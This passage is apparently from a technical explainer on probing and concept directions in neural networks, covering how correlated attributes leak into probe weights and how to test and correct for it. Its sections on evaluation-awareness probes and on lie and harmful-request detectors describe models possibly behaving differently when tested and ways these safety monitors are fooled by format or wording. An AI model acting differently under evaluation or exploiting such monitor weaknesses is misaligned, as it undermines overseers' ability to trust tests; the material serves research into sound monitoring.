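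Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish them from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is (1, 0). In the additive model, u is the pattern of the target attribute. Steering requires a pattern, because adding a vector to an activation should reproduce the change that the attribute makes.

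In another of their examples, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first measurement, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the second measurement, even though that has the same average in both classes, because this cancels some of the noise in the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone.

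The same thing happens in the model with u and v when the two directions overlap. Without the assumption that they are perpendicular, the discriminant probe's weight on v is

[ρσ² − (1−ρ²)(u·v)/4] / [σ² + (1−ρ²)|v|²/4]

The first term in the numerator comes from the correlation and moves the probe toward v when ρ is positive, while the second comes from the overlap and moves it away from v when u·v is positive. Suppose u and v have lengths 1 and 5 and a cosine of 0.5, with σ = 1. At ρ = 0 the weight on v is −0.09. A probe along u alone would have a response of 2.5 to b, and subtracting this small amount of v reduces the response to 0.3. At ρ = 0.5 the two terms happen to nearly cancel, so the weights point almost exactly along u.

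*The Geometry of Truth* describes the ρ = 0 case in language models, with the truth of a statement as the target. Another attribute varies independently of truth, but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, so logistic regression learns a direction that tilts away from the other attribute's direction. The difference of means does not tilt, because an independent attribute has the same average among true and false statements. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary from the "translation direction" along which the attribute moves activations. In the formula above, these two directions are guaranteed to coincide only if b is both uncorrelated with a and represented in a perpendicular direction.

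The choice between the two vectors can matter a great deal. *The Geometry of Truth* reports an experiment in which researchers estimated truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B from statements about cities, then added or subtracted each direction while the model judged statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse, the probe's direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the reverse. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the probe scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89, so the gap was small and neither method scored higher on both measures.

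However, a large effect does not show that a direction represents only one attribute, because a direction that includes several may change the output through any of them. In the same experiment, the researchers estimated directions from texts labeled as likely or unlikely instead of true or false. The difference of means still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13B model, and the researchers could not explain why.

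### Patterns do not remove a label correlation

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors, the probe weights that Kim and colleagues introduced. They computed the pattern by regressing the activations on the label, which gives the difference of means when the label has two values.

Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors against a concept's true direction. To find that direction, they created pairs of images with and without the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the difference between the two activations. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine did. The weights were better at separating images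 with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend patterns, such as the difference of means, for applications that need an accurate direction, and note that filters, such as the support vector machine's weights, may be better for detecting a concept.

They also show in a two-dimensional simulation that the wrong vector can give a misleading measure of sensitivity. They built a classifier that was insensitive to a concept, then measured its sensitivity along the estimated concept direction. The result was correctly zero with the difference of means, but with the probe's weights it could be positive or negative, depending on the angle of an unrelated source of variation.

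Their argument for the difference of means depends on that variation being unrelated to the label. They call everything other than the target concept a distractor, including the signals of other concepts, and prove that a distractor drops out of the pattern on average if it is independent of the label. One of their datasets meets this condition by design. It contains computer-generated birds in which one part, such as the beak or the wings, defines the class and the other parts are random. In the additive model, Δ is therefore 0 for every other attribute, so the difference of means has no leak.

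When Δ is not 0, converting a probe into a pattern does not help. Haufe and colleagues give a general formula for this conversion, which for a single probe amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations, Σₓ. A least-squares probe has weights w = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, a), where Cov(x, a) is the covariance between each entry of the activation and the label. The conversion undoes the inverse:

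Σₓw = Cov(x, a) = P(a=1)·P(a=0)·d

The probe's pattern equals the difference of means up to a scaling factor, and d is still u + Δv. In the running example, with perpendicular directions and ρ = 0.5, converting the probe to its pattern increases the weight on v from 0.09 to 0.5.

Haufe and colleagues anticipate this limit when they note that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition behind it. If the label is correlated with gender, the pattern accurately describes how activations differ between the two labels, including the differences due to gender. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

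Which lies closer to u, the weights or the difference of means, therefore depends on the data. When the other attributes are unrelated to the label but overlap with u, the difference of means converges to u, but the weights do not. When a strongly represented attribute is perpendicular to u and correlates moderately with the label, the weights can be much closer to u. In the example, their cosine with u is 0.92, compared with 0.37 for the difference of means. Researchers seldom know which case applies, and both problems can occur at once.

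### When the two attributes always occur together

At ρ = 1 the minority cells are empty, and the discriminant formula gives w ∝ u + v, the same as the difference of means. The direction is an equal mixture of the two shifts, but the probe's answers are not evenly divided between the attributes. Suppose the probe has trained on only female nurses and male professors, and then receives a male nurse, whose average activation is m + u. The boundary passes through the midpoint of the two training averages, m + (u + v)/2. His score relative to the boundary is

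(u + v)·(u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

The probe classifies the male nurse as a nurse if u is longer than v and as a professor if v is longer. The terms with u·v cancel, so this holds whether or not the directions overlap. If u has length 1 and v has length 5, his score is −12, and the probe follows gender. When the noise differs between directions, the same rule applies to lengths measured relative to the noise. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the same two cells, and it mostly followed gender. This is consistent with the rule if the network represents gender more strongly than profession.

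A 2026 experiment tested this kind of competition in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, using 37 features of text, including language, capital letters, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy. In one contest, the training passages were Spanish code and English prose, so a probe could separate them by either language or content. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code, which showed whether the probe had learned to detect Spanish or code. The experiment used the 663 pairs of features that produced usable sets of passages and tested each pair twice, once with the correlation reversed, for a total of 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features.

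The probe took the average activation over all the words of a passage. For each contest, the researcher recorded how strongly the probe favored one feature over the other on the test passages, then fitted a single strength to each feature, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts the result. For pairs left out of the fitting, the strengths predicted the winner 96.5% of the time. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 99.7% of the time.

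A single number per feature predicts so well which feature the probe follows because the score (|u|² − |v|²)/2 is the difference between two quantities that each depend on only one feature. The experiment also measured the lengths |u| and |v| directly, by computing a difference of means for each feature on data where the other feature was balanced. Features with larger differences were stronger, and the probe generally followed the feature with the larger difference.

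Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A probe for lying trained on confounded data is therefore likely to learn the co-occurring attribute. If all the lies in a dataset were emotional in tone and all the truthful passages were neutral, the probe would probably detect emotion, miss lies told in a neutral tone and flag honest emotional passages.

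The researcher placed an instruction before each passage that named the intended feature and asked the model to ignore everything else. This barely changed which feature the probe relied on, because the activations for the passage itself barely changed. When the researcher fine-tuned the whole model to classify the passages, naming the feature usually shifted the model's answers in the intended direction. Making the weaker feature more extreme, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, reversed only one of 663 probe contests.

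Averaging activations over all the words probably affects the ranking. Language and spelling change nearly every word, so they shift the average a lot, while a lie may depend on only one or two words. A probe that reads a single well-chosen token could rank the features differently. With the same averaging, the ranking was nearly identical in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

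The researcher notes that AI tools ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The biggest concern is the generated passages. The link to squared length is only approximate, since features do not add perfectly and the measured relationship is slightly curved. The pairwise ranking also did not straightforwardly carry over when six features were confounded at once instead of two.

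## Errors in detecting a concept, and tests that reveal them

Most of the detection errors caused by a leak in a concept direction occur in the minority cells. Suppose again that u has length 1, v has length 5 and is perpendicular to u, and Δ is 0.3. The difference of means is d = u + 0.3v, and the score of an activation x is d·x. Being a nurse adds d·u = 1 to the score, and being a woman adds d·v = 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The average female professor therefore scores 6.5 points higher than the average male nurse, so any threshold low enough to accept typical male nurses as nurses will also accept typical female professors.

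The discriminant probe does better but still scores female professors slightly higher than male nurses. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, its weight on v is 0.045, so being a woman adds 0.045 × 25 ≈ 1.1 to the score, while being a nurse adds 1.

### Why test accuracy hides the errors

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Most of these examples fit the correlation, so the leak pushes their scores in the right direction. The table shows the accuracy that the additive model predicts if half of the biographies are of nurses, half are of women, the noise is bell-shaped and the threshold is midway between the class averages. The clean probe's weights point along u.

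| | Majority cells (65% of examples) | Minority cells (35%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 99% | 4% | 66% |
| Discriminant probe | 85% | 48% | 72% |
| Clean probe | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The discriminant probe has the highest overall accuracy, although it is right slightly less than half the time on male nurses and female professors. A researcher choosing by test accuracy would prefer it to the clean probe. The errors are even harder to detect from overall accuracy when the correlation is stronger. At ρ = 0.9, the difference of means is right about 95% of the time overall but only about 1% of the time in the minority cells.

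With less noise, the discriminant probe would rely less on gender and make fewer of these errors. This may be why trained probes often tolerate moderate correlations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained probes on generated sentences and controlled how often two attributes, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, occurred together. The probes' scores tracked the attributes about equally well up to a training correlation of 0.5, and less well above it.

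Even balanced test data can fail to expose a leak, where the score for one attribute also depends on another. Many researchers report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the target attribute scores higher than a random example without it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares the scores a and a + αb, where α is between 0 and 1. Here a is 1 if an example has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the same for a second attribute. Under both scores, every example with the target attribute gets at least 1 and every example without it gets less than 1, so both have an AUROC of 1 even though a + αb also depends on the second attribute.

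Klein found the same problem in real probes. For each of two language models, Klein computed 70 directions that distinguish surgeons from nurses, using biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection. In the training sample, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural rates of 85% and 91%. For Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 directions had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best, 0.998. Klein then used another language model to change the subject's gender in each test biography. Changing the gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the direction.

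### A probe trained on another probe's mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can detect a concept fairly accurately without training on a single example of it. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and repeated the following steps for each of their 148 kinds of object, such as horses:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
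3. Train a second probe with these false positives as the positive examples and ordinary images without horses as the negative examples.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy on 100 new images with the object and 100 without, and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

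Visualizations suggested which features the standard and false-positive probes had in common. When the researchers generated images that strongly activated the "car" probes, the images for both versions contained vegetation and stretches of road. A map of how each part of a photograph contributed to the "building" score highlighted an upper corner, perhaps because visible sky indicates an outdoor scene.

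Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations account for a significant portion of a standard probe's accuracy. The 74% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the images used were the standard probe's own false positives. Even if the probe's direction reflected no spurious correlations and all its errors came from noise, its false positives would be images with unusually large activations along that direction, so a new probe trained on them would recover much of the same direction. Some false positives may also share real features with the target, as a cow does with a horse.

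Their other measurements are more direct. To compute what they call hard accuracy, they replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for the standard probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means. Probes they trained to match the object's outline in the image were less accurate on normal images (63.3%) but more accurate on the altered ones (59.0%). The artificial look of the altered images may explain part of the drop, since none of the ten methods tested exceeded 61% on them.

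A segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for an object comes from inside its outline. It was 16% for the standard probes, 14% for the difference of means and 23% for the outline-trained probes. A third metric, augmentation robustness, is 1 if an irrelevant change to the image doesn't move the activation along the probe's direction, and lower the more it does. For new backgrounds, it was 0.94 for the standard probes, 0.91 for the difference of means and 0.99 for the outline-trained probes. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute values, because even a random direction would score close to 1. In a space with many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most changes.

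Larger training sets (up to 250 images per class) made the standard probes more accurate, but not the difference of means. This fits the derivation of the leak, in which Δv does not shrink as the sample grows.

### Probes for whether a model is being tested

Safety tests could be misleading if a language model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also differ from user requests in format, often following a fixed template such as multiple choice.

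*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the purpose of a text from its format. Devbunova trained the standard probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 real user messages of similar length. Another language model then rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options, without mentioning a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

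For tests in a conversational format, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. The standard probe classified none of them as tests. Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four groups, so that tests and real requests both appeared in both formats. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as tests:

| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, conversational | Real requests, conversational | Real requests, benchmark format |
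|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and conversational requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Purpose and format have a Δ of 1 in the standard training set, so its labels cannot distinguish them. The new probe no longer follows format, but this does not show that it detects tests. Devbunova evaluated it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, and it may have learned other traits of those sources, such as the style of the model that did the rewriting. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use.

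Some studies hold the task fixed and add a sentence that announces either a test or ordinary use. The wording of the announcement then becomes a different correlated attribute. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired each of six announcements of a test with each of six announcements of ordinary use, and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 pairs in ten models. All the positive examples for a direction share one announcement and none of the negative examples have it, so Δ is 1 for its wording too. Two directions from the same pair of announcements had a cosine of 0.9995, even when they used different tasks. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

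Changing the wording of the announcements could reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and the evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair of announcements. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this relationship, and both of their results fall within Noël's range.

A classifier that only counted words separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.993 on the 400 prompts those studies used to score their directions. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated real use. Noël also randomly swapped the labels within each pair of examples before computing the difference of means, which removes any consistent information about testing. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of one study's published scores, partly because the score uses whichever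 layer gives the best separation. A word-count classifier and a shuffled-label direction are easy ways to check whether a high score on a given dataset is good evidence that a direction represents the concept.

### Probes for harmful requests and lies

Trigger words and phrasing can also cause errors in probes for harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several language models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases were mostly above 95%.

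Wang and colleagues then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful, depending on the model and datasets. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions. The probes also classified as harmful 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

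The recovery after paraphrasing may have occurred because the paraphrases lacked the phrasing typical of harmful prompts, or because the probes classify anything unfamiliar as harmless. In another experiment, the probes missed more than half of the harmful prompts from datasets they had not been trained on, and sometimes nearly all of them. The models themselves could recognize harm, classifying at least 96.5% of the prompts in each tested dataset correctly when asked directly.

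Lie detectors have a similar problem, and lying was among the weakest features in the 2026 contest between features on Qwen3-1.7B. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, deception-related scenarios and style among the attributes that earlier lie probes picked up. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) focused on another such attribute, whether an answer follows instructions. Models are normally supposed to be honest, so lies often break a rule, which true statements do less often.

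Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes detect truth or compliance with instructions. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?", told it to answer in square brackets, and supplied either a true answer in the wrong format, "(13)", or a false answer in the right format, "[11]". A truth detector should rank the true answer higher. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they usually ranked the false but compliant answer higher. The exception scored 0.96, but in a test about the beliefs of a fictional character it ranked every false answer above every true one.

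The researchers trained a new probe on much the same data as an earlier probe, mainly adding questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so that false answers were compliant and true ones noncompliant. AUROC on the bracket test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. A high score is unsurprising because this test closely resembles the added data. In a less similar test, the prompt told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther, and both true and false answers followed the same instructions. AUROC on that test rose from 0.885 to 0.976.

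A probe that passes tests for some spurious correlations may still be affected by others. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on three such tests, for compliance, the probability of the answer and a character's beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when the model played characters like the flat-earther.

### Choosing a test

Each of the following tests can reveal a leak that ordinary accuracy hides, but they need different data and have different blind spots:

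| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the minority cells | Labels for b and enough examples that break the correlation | Leaks from unlabeled attributes |
| Spuriousness score | The same, plus a clean probe for comparison | The same, and part of the leak if the clean probe is inaccurate |
| Hard negatives | Examples without a that resemble examples with it | Examples with a that the probe overlooks |
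| Editing b alone | A way to change b and nothing else | Leaks from attributes that nobody edits |
| Cosine with a direction for b | A direction for b | How much b changes the score, and why |

### Accuracy on the minority cells

If a probe for "nurse" does much worse on male nurses and female professors than on everyone else, it probably relies on gender. Accuracy estimates for these groups are unreliable when the groups are small. With a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points for 10 examples and 5 points for 100.

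A probe can be highly accurate in the minority cells without detecting the target attribute a. Klein points out that a score of −b ranks the examples in these cells perfectly, because those with a lack b and those without a have b. Such a probe would fail in the majority cells, so it helps to report accuracy for all four cells. A related check holds a fixed and tests, for instance, whether the probe tends to score female nurses higher than male nurses.

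These checks can also help in choosing a probe. In the surgeon and nurse experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe with the highest ordinary AUROC shifted by 22% of the gap between the occupations when Klein edited gender. The probe with the highest AUROC in the minority cells shifted by 13%, and its ordinary AUROC was only 0.001 lower.

Low minority accuracy can also mean that the task is hard. Kumar and colleagues correct for this with a spuriousness score, which they proposed for checking classifiers after concept erasure and also defined for probes:

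ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

Acc(minority) is the probe's accuracy in the minority cells, and Acc*(minority) is the accuracy of a clean probe, which does not use b, in the same cells. If the probe gets 60% right and the clean probe 90%, ψ = |1 − 0.60/0.90| ≈ 0.33. In the additive example at the start of this section, ψ is about 0.9 for the difference of means and 0.3 for the discriminant probe. For Devbunova's standard probe, ψ is about 0.97 if we treat the probe trained on all four groups as the clean one and weight both minority cells equally.

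To get a clean probe, Kumar and colleagues train on examples that all have the same value of b, such as only women. This removes the correlation but leaves less training data, so the clean probe may be inaccurate. If the clean probe reached only 70% instead of 90%, a probe with the same 60% accuracy would have ψ ≈ 0.14. ψ can also mislead because it is an absolute value, so it is positive even when the probe does better than the clean one. On synthetic sentences in which Kumar and colleagues could edit the correlated attribute, ψ had a correlation of 0.83 with how much the edits changed the classifier's predictions.

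### Hard negatives and edits

A hard negative is an example that lacks the target attribute but resembles examples that have it. Wang and colleagues' harmless lookalikes and Devbunova's reformatted user messages are hard negatives. Such tests do not require labels for b in the original dataset, but someone usually has to guess which cue the probe might be using. Collecting a probe's false positives, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did, avoids the guess, but someone then has to work out what the examples have in common. Hard negatives reveal only false positives, so a probe for nurses that misses male nurses could still pass the test by rejecting every professor.

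Editing b alone measures how much the leak affects the score. Klein divides the average change in score by the average score gap between examples with and without the target attribute, using data in which a and b are independent. In the additive example, this ratio is 7.5 for the difference of means and 1.1 for the discriminant probe. As a placebo, Klein also replaces neutral words with synonyms, which typically changes scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap.

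These edits showed that b need not be naturally connected to the target. First-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews. Klein resampled the reviews so that 90% of each class fit an artificial correlation between first-person words and negative sentiment. In the median competitive probe, adding or removing a first-person reference then moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap. The systematic effect mostly disappeared when the training data was balanced.

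Editing the target attribute doesn't show whether a probe also responds to the correlated attribute b. In restaurant reviews, all of Klein's most accurate probes for service quality responded strongly to edits about service, by 84% to 119% of the gap, but their responses to edits about food ranged from −10% to 89%.

If the directions u and v overlap, a probe can respond to b even when the training data has no correlation. This seems to have happened in the restaurant reviews, where the service and food directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Some probes trained on balanced reviews still responded to food edits by up to 28% of the gap. An edit shows that the score depends on b, whether the cause is a leak or a true overlap.

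Edits can also change more than intended. The model that reformatted Devbunova's messages filled in answers in some of them. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the messages as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

### Cosine similarity and CDRE

When editing is impractical, researchers can compare the probe with a direction for b. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure called correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE). It is the absolute cosine between the weights of a probe for the target and those of a probe for b:

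CDRE = |wₐ·w_b| / (|wₐ||w_b|)

Singh used it to study whether fine-tuned language models, rather than probes, rely on shortcuts. Singh fine-tuned two small models to classify the sentiment of short texts. In 99% of the training examples, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. After training, accuracy on ordinary text was only 69.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and 61.2% for Gemma 3 1B, and CDRE was 0.28 and 0.23. When the shortcut was a "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" label instead, accuracy was 86.0% and 88.2%, and CDRE was below 0.01. Probes could read the speaker label almost perfectly, so Singh argues that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's, not merely when a probe can read it.

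Singh's other results fit this pattern less well. With less training data, Llama was 30 percentage points less accurate without the speaker labels than with them. For a shortcut based on word overlap between two sentences, the gap was 15 points. CDRE was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 during training in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference.

A probe's score can also depend strongly on a feature when the cosine is low. In the additive example, the discriminant probe has a cosine of only 0.22 with v, yet it responds slightly more to b than to a. The cosine ignores the length of v. CDRE also ignores the sign, so it does not show whether b raises or lowers the score.

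A high cosine is also ambiguous, because it can reflect a leak or a true overlap, as with the CelebA attributes. If v is known, w·v is more useful, because it gives the size and sign of b's effect on the score. But v usually has to be estimated, and an estimate from the same correlated examples will include part of u.

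## Balancing the data and estimating within groups

With labels for the correlated attribute b, a researcher can remove the leak Δv from a concept direction, either by giving both classes the same share of examples with b or by comparing only examples with the same value of b. Four common estimators do this, and in the additive model they all converge to u, though some are noisier than others. When the effect of a depends on b, they no longer all converge to the same direction.

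The following set of 1,000 biographies has the same proportions as the earlier example, with women making up 90% of the nurses and 40% of the professors:

| | Male | Female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Nurse | 50 | 450 | 500 |

### Balancing, stratifying and regressing

Subsampling discards examples until a and b are independent. Keeping 50 random biographies from each cell makes both classes half female, so Δ is 0 and the difference of means converges to u, but this discards 800 of the 1,000 biographies.

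Weighting keeps every example. Each one gets the weight P(a)P(b)/P(a,b), which is the frequency its cell would have if a and b were independent, divided by the cell's actual frequency. Here a male nurse gets a weight of 3.5, a female professor 1.63, a female nurse 0.72 and a male professor 0.58. Both classes are then 65% female, like the whole dataset. Replicating examples, as White did to correct the smile vector, has the same effect.

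Stratification computes a separate difference of means for each value of b and then averages the results:

women: (m + u + v) − (m + v) = u

men: (m + u) − m = u

Weighting is equivalent to stratification. After weighting, each class mean is 0.65 times the mean of its women plus 0.35 times the mean of its men. The difference between the class means is therefore 0.65 times the difference among women plus 0.35 times the difference among men.

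Regression fits the additive model directly, using least squares to find the baseline and the coefficients of a and b that best predict each entry of the activation. The coefficients of a form the estimated direction, which is also a weighted average of the differences among women and among men. Each group's weight is proportional to n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are its numbers of nurses and professors. This formula gives 138 for women and 43 for men, so the weights are 76% and 24%. If the effect of a is the same in both groups and the noise is equally large in every cell, these weights give the least noisy average.

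Regression is also easier to extend to many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide the data into 1,024 groups, many of which will contain no nurses or no professors. Regression needs only ten more coefficients, but it relies on the ten shifts being additive.

### Unmixing two contaminated directions

A researcher who has already computed a difference of means for each attribute can recover u without returning to the activations. Call the two estimates dₐ and d_b. Each contains a leak from the other attribute:

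dₐ = u + Δₐv, where Δₐ = P(b=1|a=1) − P(b=1|a=0)

d_b = v + Δ_b u, where Δ_b = P(a=1|b=1) − P(a=1|b=0)

Δₐ is the gap called Δ until now. Multiplying the second equation by Δₐ and subtracting it from the first cancels v:

dₐ − Δₐd_b = u − ΔₐΔ_b u = (1 − ΔₐΔ_b)u

so

u = (dₐ − Δₐd_b) / (1 − ΔₐΔ_b)

In the set of biographies, Δₐ is 0.5. Nurses are 450 of the 650 women and 50 of the 350 men, so Δ_b is about 0.55. Subtracting half of d_b from dₐ gives 0.73u, and dividing by 0.73 restores the full length. The division does not change the direction, but it matters for steering, where the vector's length sets the size of the change.

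The derivation does not use the dot product of u and v, so the formula holds whether or not they are perpendicular. The amount to subtract depends on how often the attributes occur together, which the researcher can count from the labels, and not on the angle between dₐ and d_b.

The result is also exactly the regression coefficient. Least squares chooses coefficients û and v̂ that satisfy

Cov(x, a) = Var(a)·û + Cov(a, b)·v̂

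Cov(x, b) = Cov(a, b)·û + Var(b)·v̂

For a label with two values, Cov(x, a)/Var(a) is the difference of means dₐ, and Cov(a, b)/Var(a) is the gap Δₐ. Dividing the first line by Var(a) and the second by Var(b) gives dₐ = û + Δₐv̂ and d_b = v̂ + Δ_b û, the same equations as before. This identity holds in any dataset, so the two methods agree even when the additive model is wrong. Multiplying the two gaps gives ΔₐΔ_b = ρ², the squared correlation between the labels.

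### The cost in variance

Removing the leak makes the estimate noisier, because it then depends heavily on the minority cells. Take 1,000 examples with 475 female nurses, 25 male nurses, 25 female professors and 475 male professors, and let the noise in one entry of the activation have variance σ². The plain difference of means compares 500 nurses with 500 professors, so its variance is

σ²(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.004σ²

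The difference among men compares 25 nurses with 475 professors, and the difference among women compares 475 nurses with 25 professors. Each has a variance of σ²(1/25 + 1/475) ≈ 0.042σ². Their average has a variance of 0.021σ², about 5.3 times that of the plain difference. The 1,000 examples give only as much precision as 190 would if a and b were independent.

For regression, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). In this example ρ is 0.9, so the factor is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. It would be 1.3 at ρ = 0.5 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. Subsampling increases the variance more, since keeping 25 examples per cell gives 0.04σ², ten times the variance of the plain difference.

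Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the number of dimensions and on what the direction is for. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions with σ = 1 in each, and u and v are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 5. With the 1,000 examples above, the expected cosine with u is about 0.20 for the plain difference and 0.21 for the within-group estimate, but gender affects their scores very differently. Being a woman raises the plain difference's score by about 22.5, compared with about 1 for being a nurse. It changes the within-group estimate's score by a random amount, typically about 0.7 in either direction. With ten times as much data, the within-group estimate's cosine rises to about 0.57, while the plain difference's stays near 0.21.

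### When the effect differs between groups

The estimators also differ in what they estimate if the "nurse" shift is u for men but u + w for women. Every method that adjusts for gender then gives u + q·w, where q is the weight it places on women. For the 1,000 biographies at the start of this section:

| Method | Weight on women (q) |
|---|---|
| Weighting the nurses to match the professors' gender mix | 0.40 |
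| Subsampling to equal cells | 0.50 |
| Weighting until a and b are independent | 0.65 |
| Regression or unmixing | 0.76 |
| Weighting the professors to match the nurses' gender mix | 0.90 |

Each value of q gives the average effect of being a nurse in a different population. For a direction meant to steer biographies of men and women equally often, q should be 0.5. Regression sets q according to how many nurses and professors each group contains. This is the least noisy choice when the effect is the same in every group, but those counts have little to do with how anyone will use the direction.

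A researcher can also estimate a separate direction for each group. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts a gender direction for each profession from the text encoder of an image generator, because one gender dominates several of the professions in the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. This approach requires enough data for every combination of group and label. With only 50 male nurses, the directions for men and women would differ noticeably by chance alone.

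### Balancing a trained probe

Weighting does less for probes than for differences of means. It has no effect on a maximum-margin probe, because counting a male nurse 3.5 times does not move the examples closest to the boundary. Weighting does change a probe that is trained with a penalty or stopped early. Subsampling can also change a probe, because it removes examples.

Another option is to give the probe the label b as an extra input during training and then ignore the weight on it. The label already supplies gender, so the probe doesn't need to read it from the activation. In the discriminant model with equal noise in every direction, the remaining weights point along u. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) caution in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that this reasoning holds for ordinary least squares but not necessarily for penalized regression.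 They also point out that the method adjusts only the weights. The classifier's accuracy still benefits from the extra label, so it doesn't measure how well the activations alone predict the target.

### Biased accuracy in brain decoding

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict a trait from brain scans, and Snoek and colleagues compared the usual remedies on real and simulated data. For the real data, they predicted gender from scans of 122 women and 95 men. The correlated attribute was brain size, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with gender. Without correction, the classifiers scored up to about 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Brain size alone gave about 0.8, so a successful correction should have lowered the score.

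Subsampling people until size and gender were no longer significantly correlated left 117 people in one analysis and 131 in another, yet the classifiers often scored as well as before or better. Snoek and colleagues found that the people removed were disproportionately those the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. In a simulated dataset they chose because it showed the effect clearly, subsampling raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. A classifier trained on the examples that were kept misclassified 20% of them and 75% of the removed ones.

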